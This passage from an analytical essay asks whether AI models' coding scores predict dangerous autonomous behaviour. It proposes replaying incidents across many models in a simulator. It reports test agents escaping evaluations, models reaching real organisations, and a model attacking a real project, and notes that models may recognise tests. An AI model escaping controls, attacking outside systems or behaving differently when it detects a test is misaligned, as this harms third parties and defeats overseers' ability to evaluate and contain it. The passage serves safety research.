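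Test conditions also differ. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations during evaluations. A company that tests its models more aggressively may have more accidents even if its models are no more dangerous. Companies often run such tests on unreleased systems, so the models most likely to appear in these incidents often have no public scores.

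None of the systems identified in the incidents was a weak coder, which fits the idea that serious autonomous harm requires a capable system. But attackers have little reason to choose weak models, and companies have little reason to run the hardest hacking tests on them, so their absence from the record is only slight evidence that a low coding score can rule out danger.

Replaying an incident with many models would allow a fairer comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute has already replayed the situation in which Mythos 5 attacked a real project, using a simulator instead of the internet. If researchers gave a few dozen models the same situation, scaffold and safeguards, they could compare each model's rate of harmful behaviour with its coding score. A model might still detect that the replay is a test, but its popularity and its developer's openness would no longer affect the result.
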